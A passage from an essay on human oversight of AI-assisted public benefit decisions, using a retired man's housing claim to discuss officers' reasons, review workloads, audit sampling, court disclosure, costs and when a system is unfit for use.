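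She should then write the reasons for the decision herself. Software could correct her spelling or point out that she has not mentioned the arrears, but she should explain why the facts make the tenancy non-commercial. This keeps the discipline of giving reasons but gives up some of the time that automated drafting would save.

She also needs permission and time to disagree. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload for each shift and written authority to override or halt the system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with serious effects, two people should review the case independently, with a documented way to settle any disagreement. The checklist also recommends testing staff regularly without the software, which would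 show whether they can still assess a tenancy unaided.

The officer's decision must also replace the system's output in later proceedings. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that prison staff had lowered inmates' risk ratings and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the original scores when opposing parole. When an officer rejects a recommendation, the council should not let a colleague later treat it as independent evidence against the claimant.

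### After the letter

People cannot challenge the use of a system they don't know about. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, reports on its page *What we do* that the existing ways of finding out about public bodies' use of AI leave people unable to scrutinise or challenge decisions. Its register listed 55 tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025, according to *Public law litigation in the automated state*. The retired man can learn from a register that his council uses a system, but only from his letter what part it played in his claim. The letter should also state whether the runs or models disagreed, even if the officer had good reasons of her own for refusing him.

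If the person affected asks for a reconsideration, a different officer should assess their evidence afresh, without seeing the first recommendation. Running the same model again would repeat any consistent mistake, and running it until the answer changed would make the result depend on chance again. The person should also be able to add evidence, such as bank statements.

If the case reaches a court, the council should hand over the logs, the officer's first note and the results of its disagreement tests. These records would help a judge see whether the officer had applied the right test herself, but the judge would still lack the skill or time to investigate a model. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has said that judicial review is poorly suited to scrutinising automated decisions, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme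 of reform*. A court may therefore need an independent expert who can rerun the claim on a preserved copy of the system.

Some faults can be seen only by comparing many decisions. An auditor with access to the council's files could look for pairs of claimants with the same rent, paperwork and arrears but different results, which the retired man cannot do himself. The auditor could also rerun old claims with only the surname changed, or run them through another model.

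The EDPS gives 10% as an example of how many logs to sample, and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If a rare fault affects 10 of 1,000 decisions, a random 10% sample will miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Auditors should therefore add claims on which models gave different results, refusals by officers who rarely depart from the draft, and decisions made just after an update. If they find a fault, the council should repair the software and reopen the affected claims, since many of the claimants will never have appealed.

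### Cost, formality and refusal

This oversight could use up the time the software was supposed to save. Zhang and colleagues paid less than one US cent for three identical requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, so eleven would cost about three cents, though a full benefit file would cost more than their short contract questions. Officers' time costs far more than computing. If each review takes half an hour, the 80 disputed claims in the earlier example would take 40 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. The council would still have to pay for testing, logs and audits, which a small authority might share with others.

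Delay can also harm people, such as disabled applicants who wait months for money they are due. Ferrari Zumbini reports that the Trump administration reduced human oversight of federal AI because it believed too much oversight slows innovation. The EDPS is more moderate and accepts lighter checks for less risky uses. A council could reasonably skip the eleven runs for a system that sorts its post, but not for one whose wrongful refusal could make the retired man lose his home.

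Oversight can also become a formality. Ascher and Lewis describe a Department of Government Efficiency plan that would have given a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal regulations, and about a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has abandoned its duty to deliberate, and they consider substantial human involvement necessary but not sufficient.

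The EDPS recommends keeping reviewers alert by planting errors in their work and measuring how many they catch. That works for errors such as a misread rent figure, but there may be no error to catch when two defensible drafts reach opposite conclusions. The council could instead adapt the university admissions experiment by giving officers closed claims and randomly varying which draft each officer sees. If officers refuse 60% of the claims when the draft recommends refusal and 35% when it recommends payment, the choice of draft changes the outcome for at least a quarter of the claimants, and the council would know that its review was not working.

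Human control can do harm as well. Ferrari Zumbini recounts how officials in the Chinese province of Henan manipulated a Covid health-code system in 2022 to stop hundreds of people from travelling to a protest about a financial scandal. Overrides of a system therefore need their own log and their own auditor, preferably one who does not answer to the officials making them.

Some uses may be so unsuitable that the authority should refuse them. The EDPS says that if a system often needs human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the authority should not put it into service until it has dealt with the underlying risks. An authority can sensibly send one claim in ten to an officer, but if half the claims need her attention, the system is not ready, and having her correct it may only make it look safer than it is.

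Coglianese thinks that if an agency has shown that a tool performs better than its staff, deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary. This is a strong argument against a general ban, especially where officials disagree as widely as the asylum judges in Miami did. It is weaker when applied to the retired man's claim, because a better success rate would not give him the reasons the council owes him.

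The council could also limit the model to listing the evidence missing from his file and the questions to ask his niece, rather than ban it or let it recommend payment or refusal. If different runs produced different lists, the officer could combine them and check every item, which she cannot do with two opposite recommendations.
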